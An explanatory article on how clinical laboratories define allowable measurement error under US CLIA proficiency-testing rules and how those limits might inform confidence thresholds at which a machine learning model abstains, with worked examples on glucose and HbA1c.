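# When Should a Model Decline? Abstention Thresholds and Accuracy Standards in Clinical Laboratories

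## How laboratories define tolerable error and how models abstain

Clinical laboratories test blood, urine, cells and tissue so that clinicians can diagnose disease and adjust treatment. Because no measurement is exact, laboratory scientists have spent decades working out how wrong a result may be before it misleads a doctor, and regulators and professional bodies publish limits for many common tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now do some of the same work, including estimating blood values, sorting images of cells and interpreting reports. A model can also estimate its confidence in each answer and leave the case to a person when that confidence falls below a threshold, which someone has to choose. Laboratories and machine learning researchers mean different things by "error", so it is hard to take this threshold directly from the published limits.

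### From the vein to the report

Suppose a doctor orders a blood glucose test. A nurse draws blood into a tube, labels it and sends it to the laboratory. Staff there register the tube, spin it to separate the cells from the liquid, and load it onto an analyser, which usually measures the glucose once. Software or a technologist checks the result, and the laboratory sends it to the doctor, who reads it and acts on it. Laboratory staff call the steps before the measurement preanalytical, the measurement analytical, and the steps after it postanalytical.

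Most reported laboratory errors happen before the specimen is analysed. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, an analysis of voluntary incident reports, counted 252 preanalytical errors (77.1%), 44 analytical errors (13.5%) and 26 postanalytical errors (8.0%). Improper specimen collection accounted for 83 errors, and 39 began with the doctor's order. *Preanalytical Errors in Clinical Laboratory Testing at a Glance* puts the preanalytical share at 60–70%. Voluntary reports include only what somebody noticed, and a missing label is easier to notice than an analyser that reads 4% high, so measurement may cause more errors than these counts suggest. The distinction between stages still matters because the usual error limits apply only to the measurement, so a perfectly measured glucose from the wrong patient's tube meets all of them.

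### Bias, imprecision and allowable error

A measuring method can go wrong through bias, a constant offset from the true value, and through imprecision, the random scatter of repeated results. Laboratories express the scatter as a standard deviation (SD), or as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the SD as a percentage of the average. They estimate bias and imprecision by measuring control material repeatedly. The true value of a control is often unknown (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024, *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*), so a laboratory may compare its average with that of other laboratories using the same equipment and reagents. Bias then means the difference from the group's average, which is a good estimate of the difference from the true value only if the group is large and its data are sound.

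If a glucose control has a target of 100 mg/dL and the laboratory's results average 102 mg/dL with an SD of 2 mg/dL, the bias is +2 mg/dL and the CV is about 2%.

Before the mid-1970s, laboratories judged the two figures separately. According to Westgard and Westgard, in *Total Analytic Error*, the habit came from analytical laboratories that measured each sample several times and so averaged out most of the scatter. A clinical laboratory typically measures a patient's sample once, and the patient gets the bias and the scatter together. In 1974 Westgard, Carey and Wold proposed adding them:

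total error = bias + 2 SD

For the glucose method, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6 mg/dL. The laboratory compares this with the allowable error, the largest difference from the true or target value that a standard accepts for the test. Westgard and Westgard use 10% for a laboratory glucose in one of their illustrations, which is 10 mg/dL here, so the method passes.

A worse method, with a bias of 6 mg/dL and the same SD of 2, has a total error of exactly 10, so it also passes. But if the scatter follows a normal distribution, the first method gives an error of more than 10 mg/dL about once in 30,000 results, and the second about once in 44. With the same allowable error, a larger multiplier on the SD can separate the two methods, and later recommendations raised it from 2 to 4, 5 and 6. With a multiplier of 4, the better method only just passes and the worse one fails.

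The laboratory's model of error includes a frequency. *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory* (Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues, 2018) defines total analytical error as the maximum error that a single result can show with a certain probability, such as 95% or 99%. A limit printed as "±10%" omits that probability, although it is part of the calculation. The single figure also doesn't show how much of the error is bias and how much is scatter, and Oosterhuis and colleagues note that the two have quite different effects on how many patients get a false positive or a false negative.

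The limit itself has to come from somewhere. Gruber and colleagues give the usual order of preference: studies of what happens to patients, which exist for only a few tests; then biological variation, the natural fluctuation of a substance within and between people; then whatever current technology achieves. A common formula for the biological route, which Fraser and Petersen proposed in 1993, is

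allowable error = 0.25 × √(CVI² + CVG²) + 1.65 × 0.5 × CVI

where CVI is the variation within one person and CVG the variation between people. For a substance with a CVI of 6% and a CVG of 8%, this gives 2.5 + 4.95, or about 7.5%. Oosterhuis and colleagues report a serious objection. The left-hand term is the largest acceptable bias if there is no scatter, and the right-hand term allows for the largest acceptable scatter if there is no bias. Adding them lets a method have both at once, and more results then fall outside the intended limits.

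### A predictor that may decline

Machine learning researchers start from the individual case. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines a selective predictor as a pair of functions, f and g. The predictor f produces an answer for a case x, and the selection function g determines whether the model gives that answer (g(x) = 1) or abstains (g(x) = 0). In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold τ and accepts the case if the score is higher.

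Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage: φ(g) = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(g)

Here E is the average over cases, Y is the truth, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a finite list of cases, coverage is the fraction of cases answered, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong.

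Imagine a model that judges from blood counts whether each of ten patients lacks iron.

| Case | Confidence | Model's judgement | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | answers | answers |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | answers | answers |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | answers | answers |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | answers | answers |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | answers | answers |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | answers | answers |
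| 7 | 0.78 | right | answers | declines |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | answers | declines |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | answers | declines |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | declines | declines |
| **Coverage** | | | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| **Selective risk** | | | 2/9 = 22% | 1/6 = 17% |

The higher threshold removes one wrong answer and two right ones. Raising it again, to 0.90, leaves five answers and increases the selective risk to 20%, because one of the five, case 4, is a mistake with a confidence of 0.93. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this kind of failure as the gap between a model's accuracy at a given coverage and the accuracy of a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Since seven answers are right, a perfect ordering would have no mistakes in its top six. This model has one, so its gap at 60%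 coverage is 17 percentage points. At 90% coverage the gap is zero, since any nine of these ten cases include at least two mistakes.

Low confidence also covers only some of the reasons to decline. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways or the model fits it badly, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn the boundary between two diagnoses but not which patients are unusual, so they can be confident and wrong about a patient unlike those in their training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite one remedy, a separate filter that stops a model from making predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on.

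For a yes-or-no judgement, "wrong" needs no explanation. For a number it does, because hardly any estimate is exactly right. Hendrickx and colleagues handle this with a tolerance: the system should decline where the prediction would differ from the truth by more than a set amount, which is zero for categories and greater than zero for numbers. A laboratory's allowable error can serve as that amount. If the limit is 10 mg/dL, an estimate of 108 for a true glucose of 100 counts as right and an estimate of 112 counts as wrong, and the selective risk becomes the share of released estimates that miss by more than the allowable error. Nothing in the limit determines τ. (Conformal prediction, which puts a range around an estimate with a chosen rate of success, is one way to connect them, and it too needs somebody to choose the rate.)

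### What a confidence of 90% has to mean

Calibration in a laboratory usually means adjusting an instrument against a reference material, but a model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain and did not report calibration.

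Without calibration, a confidence threshold of 0.90 does not correspond to any particular error rate. The five answers above 0.90 in the table have an average confidence of 0.95, but only four are right. Five cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, but if the pattern held over thousands, a laboratory that chose 0.90 to have at most one error in ten would get two in ten.

Engineers can repair this by rescaling the scores after training, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that rescaling cannot close the gap to a perfect ordering if it keeps the scores in the same order. If case 4's score drops from 0.93 to 0.80 and the other scores move down in step, case 4 still ranks above case 5. This kind of calibration makes the threshold meaningful without changing the ranking, which determines the mistakes the threshold catches.

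A laboratory could also run the model on the laboratory's own past cases and count the errors above each possible confidence threshold, rather than take the stated confidence at face value. The confidence scores would then only need to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. However, the count holds only for patients like those in the sample, and Kompa and colleagues warn that typical values may change when a model moves from one hospital to another.

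### Chow's rule

The best-known formula for a threshold comes from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, wanted a machine reading numerals in magnetic ink on business documents to reject a smudged character when a guess would be too risky. He set out the theory in 1957 and the simple threshold in 1970, in papers that *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. Chow gave a cost to each outcome. The machine should reject a character when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t, where

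t = (cost of declining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If correct answers carry no penalty, a model should decline when its probability of error exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error.

Suppose a declined case costs 5 units, for a technologist's time and the delay, and a wrong answer costs 50. Then t = 5/50 = 0.1, and the model should answer when its confidence is above 90%. At 94% confidence, answering costs 0.06 × 50 = 3 units on average, which is less than declining. At 88%, it costs 6, which is more. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the confidence falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a declining cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Poor calibration far from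 the threshold may therefore do no harm.

Chow's 1970 paper also shows that if the probabilities are correct, the selective risk can never exceed t. It will usually be well below t, because most answered cases are safer than the borderline ones. A borderline case has a probability of error of about t, so with t = 0.1 the laboratory has to send about ten more cases to a person to prevent one more error.

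All of this depends on the probabilities being right. With the 0.90 threshold, the ten patients above produce one wrong answer, which counts as 50 units, and five declined cases, which count as 25, for a total of 75. Sending all ten to a technologist would have totaled 50, so the laboratory would have done better without the model even though the threshold was calculated correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

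Costs are hard to state, and the cost of declining should include the mistakes of the person who takes over. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two alternatives. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and have the model answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as small as possible. Either way, someone has to choose a number that the model doesn't supply, as with Chow's costs.

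### Three meanings of "standard"

It is tempting to say that the number should come from the professional standard. People use that word for at least three things.

A regulatory minimum is a requirement that a laboratory must meet by law. In the United States it comes from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* defines allowable error as the total error that CLIA permits. Outside bodies check compliance through proficiency testing, in which they send laboratories samples with undisclosed target values and grade the results.

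Professional guidelines, which are expert advice on good practice, often don't specify how much error is tolerable. *EP21*, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), provides a method for estimating total error, but the user selects the allowable limit before the evaluation begins. Gruber and colleagues state that no generally accepted limits exist and that the laboratory director has to define them, preferably after consulting clinicians. The director can choose from many published limits, but these can differ widely. *Using Sigma metrics to establish analytical product performance requirements* compared six sources of limits for prostate-specific antigen, a blood test used in prostate cancer screening. None of the limits were based on clinical outcomes, and among those said to be based on biological variation, the loosest was four times the tightest. Limits also change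 over time. The College of American Pathologists accepted an error of 7% for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, when Westgard and Westgard wrote their article, but Oosterhuis and colleagues gave the limit as 6% in 2018.

The legal standard of care is the level of skill and caution that a profession, or a court judging it, expects of a competent practitioner. It applies to conduct, typically after a patient has been harmed and someone alleges negligence, and it need not include a number.

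An allowable error of 10 mg/dL defines when a glucose estimate counts as wrong, but it doesn't set the confidence below which a model must decline. Setting that threshold also requires deciding whether one wrong estimate in 44 is tolerable, or only one in 30,000, and how many cases the laboratory can hand to its staff. If no regulator, guideline or court has made those decisions, it is an open question who should.

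## The US accuracy limits for blood tests

In the United States, federal rules under CLIA limit how wrong a result may be for dozens of common blood tests. Most of the previous limits dated from 1992. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the CLIA program, published new ones with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in July 2022, and the organisations that run proficiency testing have applied them since 1 January 2025.

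### Five samples, three times a year

US laboratories that perform more than the simplest tests must enrol in an approved proficiency testing program. CMS (2022) put the number of such laboratories at about 36,000. For most blood tests, the program sends each laboratory at least five samples three times a year. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the government's online text of the regulations, requires laboratories to test these samples as they test patients' samples, with the same staff, the same method and the same number of runs. Staff may not discuss their results with another laboratory before the deadline for submitting them. A laboratory that deliberately sends these samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

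The program grades results against a target value, often without an independent way to know the true value. The target may be the average of all participants after removing outliers, or a value from a reference method. If no reference method is available, it may be the average of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments and reagents. According to CMS, programs generally use peer groups. Proficiency samples are processed material, and some analysers respond to them differently than to fresh blood (a "matrix effect"). Comparing a laboratory with its peers avoids marking it down for this effect.

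Peer grouping also hides errors that the whole group shares. If every analyser of one make reads glucose 5% high, the group's average is 5% high too, and all the laboratories that own one can pass. CMS acknowledged that the same limits are more tolerant in practice when they are applied around a peer group's average instead of a reference value. The old rules required programs to demonstrate a matrix effect before they used peer groups. Programs typically skipped this step because the work is slow and expensive, and the 2022 rule dropped the requirement.

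eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least 80% of a laboratory's results for a chemistry test, or four out of five, to fall inside the limit, and gives a laboratory that returns no results a zero. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance". The first time, CMS may order training or technical help instead of a sanction, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it cannot show that it has dealt with the problem. If CMS suspends the laboratory's certification for that test, the suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two consecutive events before CMS will consider reinstating it. ACHC's *Mandatory Citations*, guidance from a private accreditor, also requires a laboratory to stop running a test for six months after a second unsuccessful performance.

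So the law does attach a frequency to its limits: at most one sample in five may miss. It is a weak check, though. Suppose that one in ten of a laboratory's glucose results is wrong by more than the limit, and that the misses are random. The chance that two or more of the five samples miss is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

A laboratory that misses one result in ten passes 92% of its testing events and has about a 2% chance of failing two of the three in a year. A laboratory that misses one result in a hundred passes 99.9%. Both will normally have a clean record, even though the first makes ten times as many errors.

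Before a transfusion, laboratories check the patient's blood for unexpected antibodies that could attack the donor's cells. CMS's 2022 rule raised the pass mark for detecting these antibodies from 80% to 100%. Even so, a laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong would get five out of five samples right 59% of the time.

### The limits since 2025

Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* lists the old and new limits side by side. Five of them are shown below. Where a limit has two figures, the larger one applies.

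| Test | Old limit | Limit since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | ±10% or 6 mg/dL | ±8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | ±15% or 0.3 mg/dL | ±10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
| HbA1c | none | ±8% |
| Potassium | ±0.5 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| Hemoglobin | ±7% | ±4% |

When a test has both a percentage limit and a fixed limit, the larger one applies. For creatinine, the 10% limit applies only above 2.0 mg/dL, because below that level the fixed limit of 0.2 mg/dL is larger. At 1.0 mg/dL, an ordinary value for a healthy adult, the law therefore allows an error of 20%. CMS uses these fixed limits because methods are less accurate at low concentrations and doctors often don't need such precision there.

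The agencies tightened the limits because instruments had improved since 1992, laboratories were failing less often, and peer grouping had made the old limits even looser. Medicine had also changed since the first list was drawn up, when HbA1c and troponin, a marker of heart attacks, were not in routine use. The new rule added 29 substances and removed five. MLO's *Have you heard about the (other) major regulatory change this year?* (2024), a trade magazine article by an employee of the quality-control company Westgard QC, compares the old testing to a rubber stamp.

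To choose each limit, CMS asked the programs to regrade two years of real results under several possible limits. It wanted a limit that 1–2% of laboratories would miss on any one sample. When a proposed limit did badly in these simulations, CMS changed it. For white blood cell counts, it raised the limit from the proposed 5% to 10%. Commenters wanted 12% for LDL cholesterol, the accuracy target of the National Cholesterol Education Program, but CMS kept 20% after running the simulation.

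That 1–2% is the closest thing in the rule to a chosen error rate. It reflects the share of laboratories that the agency was prepared to mark wrong, given the equipment they had. According to *Compliance to specifications in an external quality assurance program*, a study of a voluntary scheme, mandatory schemes normally set broad limits to exclude only a few poor performers, while schemes that aim to improve performance use stricter limits.

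CMS also objects to other uses of the limits, saying that proficiency testing is "not intended, nor suited, to provide goals for analytical accuracy". It says laboratories should base those goals on clinical needs and on the manufacturer's approved labelling. Many use the federal figures anyway, and the MLO article tells readers to take their allowable error from CLIA. A developer who took an AI model's tolerance from the same table would also be going against the agency's advice.

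### Eight percent or six

The longest argument over the new rule concerned HbA1c, the share of a person's hemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. *Could continuous subcutaneous glucose sensors (CGMS) be repurposed to diagnose diabetes* reports that results originally varied between laboratories by up to 20%, and more recently by about 3.5%. By 2010 the test was good enough for the American Diabetes Association to adopt it for diagnosis, with a cut-off of 6.5%.

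Much of the improvement came from the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), which has worked with manufacturers since 1996 to make results comparable. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which runs a large proficiency testing program, also tightened its grading limit. Genzen and Sacks (2024), who sit on CAP's chemistry committee, report that the limit went from 15% in 2007 to 12% in 2008, 10% in 2009 and 6% by 2014. More than 95% of participants pass at 6%. The American Proficiency Institute, another large program, still used 20%.

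In 2019, CMS proposed a federal limit of 10%. Many organisations and individuals asked for 6%, and some for 5%. They argued mainly that laboratories had already shown they could do better than 10%. They also feared that manufacturers would let their assays deteriorate if the law required less accuracy, and that a loose limit would undo the standardization program's work.

CMS replied that the limit was meant to catch laboratories that perform worse than their peers, and that manufacturers should not treat it as a goal. CAP had tightened its grading for years without any federal requirement and could continue to do so. CMS also noted that testing programs use different kinds of samples. CAP's survey uses whole blood with target values from a reference method, and such samples are "commutable", meaning that they behave in an analyser as a patient's blood does. Other programs send processed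 material that may not. In the first simulations, laboratories that received non-commutable samples did worse, especially at limits below 10%, and it wasn't clear whether their methods or the samples were to blame. A tight limit could therefore have failed sound laboratories and left patients without access to the test. One program suggested 6% for commutable samples and 10% for the rest, but the CLIA limits apply regardless of sample type. CMS then asked for new simulations at 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%, found that laboratories could meet a limit tighter than 10%, and chose 8%.

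The fairness argument is a good one, but it applies only to mailed samples. For whole blood, the agency's own method suggests a limit closer to 6%. NGSP reports that in the second CAP survey of 2026, the CV across all laboratories and methods was between 2.5% and 2.7%. If those results followed a normal curve around the true value with a CV of 2.6%, about 2% of them would fall outside a 6% limit and only 0.2% would fall outside an 8% limit. CMS had been aiming for 1–2% outside the limit. Actual results don't fit the curve exactly, because some methods have a consistent bias. In the first survey of 2026, NGSP found pass rates for individual methods from 77.3% to 100%.

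Since 2025, CAP has graded each HbA1c result in its whole-blood survey twice, against the government's 8% limit and against its own 6% limit for accreditation. A laboratory that reports 6.9 for a sample with a target of 6.5 is off by 6.2%, so it passes the federal limit but fails CAP's. *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards*, in Medical Lab Management, also points out that a result can pass one limit and fail the other. CAP doesn't report the stricter grade to accreditation agencies, according to Genzen and Sacks, but NGSP notes that accredited laboratories in the survey have to document corrective action for results outside 6%. The federal limit is itself much stricter for laboratories that used to be graded at 20%.

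Manufacturers face a third standard. To certify an assay, the NGSP requires at least 36 of 40 results to be within 5% of the expected value. This specifies both the size of the allowed error and how often results may exceed it (one in ten), whereas "±8%" alone specifies only the size. However, the test covers one instrument and one lot of reagents at the manufacturer's own site, so passing it provides little evidence of accuracy in routine hospital use.

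### What an 8% error does at the cut-off

HbA1c is reported as a percentage, and the federal limit allows an error of 8% of the true value. If the true value is 6.5%, the error can be up to 0.52 percentage points in either direction, so a laboratory may report anything from about 6.0% to 7.0%. A doctor would tell a patient with a result of 6.0% that they are at raised risk of diabetes, but would diagnose diabetes if the same patient's result were 7.0%.

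With an 8% limit, an "acceptable" error can put anyone whose true value is between about 6.02 and 7.07 on the wrong side of the cut-off. The stricter 6% limit narrows this range to between 6.13 and 6.91, but any limit above zero leaves some range where this can happen.

An ordinary error can also be enough to misclassify a patient. A laboratory with no bias and a CV of 2% misses the 8% limit about once in 16,000 tests. If a patient's true HbA1c is 6.7, the laboratory's results will have an SD of 0.134, which puts the 6.5 cut-off 1.5 SDs below the true value. About 7% of results for this patient will be below 6.5, and virtually all of those will be within the 8% limit. Doctors usually want a second abnormal result before they diagnose someone without symptoms, which protects patients better against a falsely high reading than against a falsely low one.

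For this reason, some advice depends on where the result falls. *Point-of-care HbA1c testing in a tertiary, university referral center* compared rapid HbA1c tests with a laboratory reference method. The two correlated strongly, but the rapid test misclassified enough patients to matter. The study concludes that the rapid test can support quick treatment decisions when HbA1c is clearly high, but that results near a diagnostic or treatment threshold need laboratory confirmation. This deferral rule is based on how close a result is to a medical decision threshold, not on the allowable error.

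### From a limit to a frequency

A laboratory that knows its own bias and imprecision can work out how often it will break a given limit. Suppose that its results follow a normal curve whose centre is off by the bias. The distance from that centre to the nearer limit is the allowable error minus the size of the bias, and dividing by the imprecision expresses the distance in SDs:

sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / imprecision

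All three figures have to be in the same units, either percentages or the units of the test. Sigma is the largest multiplier that could replace the 2 in the 1974 total error formula without the total exceeding the limit.

The better of the two glucose methods described earlier has a bias of 2 mg/dL and an SD of 2 mg/dL at a concentration of 100 mg/dL. Under the new federal limit of 8%, its sigma is (8 − 2) / 2 = 3. If its results follow a normal curve, about one in 740 falls outside the limit, nearly all of them on the side of the bias, because the limit on the other side is 5 SDs away. Under the old limit of 10%, its sigma was 4 and about one result in 30,000 fell outside. The worse method, with a bias of 6 mg/dL, drops from a sigma of 2 to a sigma of 1, and about one in six of its results now falls outside the limit.

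Only the definition of a wrong result has changed, and neither method measures any worse than before. *Six SIGMA-based quality assessment of biochemical analytes* compared the old and new limits for 17 tests in a working laboratory. Triglycerides had a sigma of at least 6 under the old limit of 25% and between 3 and 4 under the new limit of 15%. Conversely, a wide limit can make a laboratory look better than it is. *Longitudinal Sigma-Metric Profiling of Two Clinical Chemistry Platforms* warns that some very high sigma values come from a wide limit and don't discriminate finely between methods.

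The metric has other weaknesses. A method with no bias and a CV of 2.67% also has a sigma of 3 against an 8% limit, but its results can exceed the limit in either direction, so it produces twice as many large errors (0.27%) as the glucose method. A bias estimated against a peer group leaves out any error that the whole group shares. The normal curve describes an analyser's routine variation and does not account for errors such as a clot in the sampling needle or another patient's blood in the tube.

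With those reservations, sigma can be used to estimate how often results will break a printed limit, but someone still has to decide which sigma is high enough. The MLO article follows the convention that 6 is world class and 3 is the minimum. Gruber and colleagues recommend using sigma to decide how often to run control samples, with more frequent checks for methods with a low sigma. CLIA sets no minimum sigma, and the proficiency tests hardly impose one. According to MLO, failures become a worry only at a sigma of 2.3 or lower. Even that threshold is cautious, at least for a laboratory whose performance is steady, because at 2.3 about 1.1% of results break the limit and the laboratory would fail roughly one event in 900.

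### Where a limit should come from

The profession has tried to agree on how to choose the limits. A consensus conference in 1999 ranked the approaches, and the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine reconsidered them in Milan in 2014. The three Milan models, described earlier, base limits on patient outcomes, biological variation and the state of the art.

The ideal evidence on outcomes would be a trial comparing patients' health under different accuracy standards. CMS called this the most defensible approach but said it wasn't feasible. Indirect evidence is easier to get. A researcher can model how many people a given error would misclassify, as in the HbA1c example above, but someone then has to decide how many misclassifications are acceptable.

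Basing the limits on biological variation avoids that question. The less a substance fluctuates in a healthy person, the more precise the analyser has to be. CMS reasoned that variation between people matters most for diagnosis and variation within one person matters most for monitoring. It couldn't know which purpose a given test would serve, so it combined both kinds of variation. Commenters objected that the published estimates were changing, that some were too large because they included the imprecision of the assays used to make them, and that biological variation has no direct link to patient outcomes.

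The agency replied to these objections that biological variation was the only tenable basis for new limits. It added that errors in the estimates had probably made a negligible difference, because it had checked every limit against real proficiency results and discarded any that was unworkable. Of the 53 percentage limits for which it had biological data, 34 were at least as strict as the data called for. The other 19 were looser because current methods couldn't have met stricter ones, so in practice the third Milan model took precedence over the second.

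Basing limits on what laboratories can achieve makes sense in a law that can close down a test, because a limit that most laboratories fail would mainly reduce the amount of testing. But such a limit is circular as a statement of medical need, because it describes what analysers could do when it was set. It also goes out of date as analysers improve, which is how the 1992 limits came to look so generous. The 8% limit for HbA1c is likewise based on what laboratories proved able to meet, with samples of mixed quality.

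### Total error or measurement uncertainty

Laboratory scientists also disagree about what they should be limiting. The main alternative to total error comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which international standards bodies first published in 1993. On this view, a laboratory that knows its method reads 2% high should correct for it. Some doubt remains about the scatter, the correction and the value of the calibrating material. The laboratory expresses each of these as a standard deviation and combines them:

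u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Doubling u gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

For an HbA1c method with a bias of 2% and a CV of 2%, the total error is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6%. Under the uncertainty approach, the laboratory first removes the bias. If the correction is uncertain by 0.5%, the combined uncertainty is u = √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06%, and doubling it gives a range of about ±4.1%. A result of 6.5 becomes 6.5 ± 0.27.

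Defenders of total error reply that this assumes a correction many hospital laboratories can't make. The manufacturer sets the calibration, and the laboratory may know its bias only relative to a peer group. The patient still gets the uncorrected result. Total error also suits proficiency testing, where a program compares one result with one target and decides whether it passes. Oosterhuis and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2018 and found error methods simpler, more intuitive and more practical.

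Supporters of the uncertainty approach think that an allowance for bias encourages laboratories to tolerate it. Bias is particularly harmful when patients move between laboratories. If one laboratory reads 8% low and another 8% high, both are within the federal limit, but a patient with a true HbA1c of 6.5 could get a result of 6.0 from the first and 7.0 from the second. The uncertainty approach can also account for biological variation, specimen handling and other sources of uncertainty outside the analyser, which a limit on measurement error leaves out. Oosterhuis and colleagues accept these advantages in principle, but say that the strength of uncertainty methods has yet to be demonstrated in laboratory medicine. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

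Uncertainty is more useful than allowable error for deciding when to withhold an answer, because it describes the individual result. If the corrected method above gives a reading of 6.7, the true value has about a 93% chance of being 6.5 or higher, assuming that nearby values were equally likely beforehand. An allowable error of 8% doesn't give this probability for any patient. Whether 93% is high enough to tell someone that they have diabetes is still a medical judgement.

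## A model that estimates a blood value

An AI model can estimate a blood value that nobody has measured, using the patient's other test results, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or smartwatch readings. The estimate is in the same units the laboratory uses, so the allowable error for that test applies to it directly. If a published limit can be turned into an abstention threshold at all, it should be possible for these models.

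### From allowable error to a threshold

Suppose that a model estimates a patient's glucose at 100 mg/dL, where the federal limit of 8% allows an error of 8 mg/dL. To decide whether to release the estimate, the laboratory also needs to know how far off it is likely to be. Many models can supply this as a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to each value that the true glucose might have. Assume that it is a normal curve centred on the estimate, and call its standard deviation the spread, s. The laboratory releases the estimate only if

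P(|error| ≤ A) ≥ 1 − α

where A is the allowable error and α is the highest acceptable probability of a larger one. For a normal curve,

P(|error| ≤ A) = 2Φ(A/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the centre.

If the spread is 4 mg/dL, the limit is 2 standard deviations away and the probability is about 95%. If the spread is 3 mg/dL, the limit is 2.67 standard deviations away and the probability is about 99%. A laboratory that requires 99% therefore releases only the second estimate, although both patients have the same estimated glucose and the same allowable error. A 99% requirement corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations, so the laboratory releases estimates with a spread of up to 8/2.58 = 3.1 mg/dL.

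The sigma metric also divides the allowable error by the scatter, but it describes a method, which has much the same scatter for every patient. A model's spread can differ from one patient to the next. If the spread were the same for every patient, the laboratory could only release all the estimates or none.

The formula also assumes that the model has no bias. If its estimates run 2 mg/dL high and nobody has noticed, the estimate with a spread of 3 has a 97.7% chance of being within the limit, instead of 99.2%.

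### Three sources for α

The limit supplies A. The laboratory has to get α from somewhere else, and there are three obvious candidates.

The proficiency testing pass mark suggests a requirement of 80%. A sound method's performance suggests a much stricter one, since the glucose method with a sigma of 3 keeps about 99.9% of its results inside the limit. Chow's rule derives α from the costs of declining and of answering wrongly. With the costs used earlier, 5 units for a declined case and 50 for a wrong answer, the requirement is 90%. It rises to 99% if a wrong answer costs 500 units.

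Suppose a group of patients all have an estimated glucose of 100 mg/dL, but the model's spread varies evenly from 2 to 7 mg/dL across them.

| Source of the requirement | Required probability | Largest spread released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency testing pass mark | 80% | 6.2 mg/dL | 85% | 7% |
| Chow's rule, costs of 5 and 50 | 90% | 4.9 mg/dL | 57% | 3% |
| Chow's rule, costs of 5 and 500 | 99% | 3.1 mg/dL | 22% | 0.3% |
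| Performance of a sound method | 99.9% | 2.4 mg/dL | 9% | 0.04% |

The allowable error is 8 mg/dL in every row. Depending on α, the same model reports an estimate for most patients or for fewer than one in ten, and the highest acceptable risk varies by a factor of 200.

It also matters whether α applies to each estimate or to their average. In the table it applies to each estimate, so the selective risk is well below α. If this model answered every patient, about 9% of its estimates would miss by more than 8 mg/dL, so an average error limit of 10% would never make it abstain. A laboratory that required 99.9% accuracy on average could answer 14% of patients, compared with 9% if each estimate had to meet that standard, but the least certain of the released estimates would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

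The proficiency testing figure is the least suitable of the three. The pass mark exists to catch failing laboratories, and was never meant to imply that wrong results are acceptable for one patient in five.

When a model's estimate takes the place of a measurement, the performance of a sound measurement method is a reasonable default standard for its accuracy. A doctor who reads "glucose 100 mg/dL" in a patient's record will treat it as a measured value and assume it has the usual reliability of one. But this standard doesn't account for what happens when the model declines. If a tube of blood is already in the laboratory, staff can run the test cheaply and accurately, so there is little reason to accept a worse estimate. For someone at home with a smartwatch, the alternative may be a trip to a clinic or no test at all.

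Chow's rule takes this into account and is the right approach in principle, but the costs are hard to establish in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that meaningful costs are difficult to work out in many applications, and give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. For glucose, the cost of an error also depends on the true value. Estimating 109 when the true value is 100 does little harm, but estimating 75 when it is 64 may hide a dangerously low blood sugar.

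The right α therefore depends on how people will use the estimate. A laboratory could reasonably use one α in an intensive care unit and another in a screening programme, even for the same model, test and limit.

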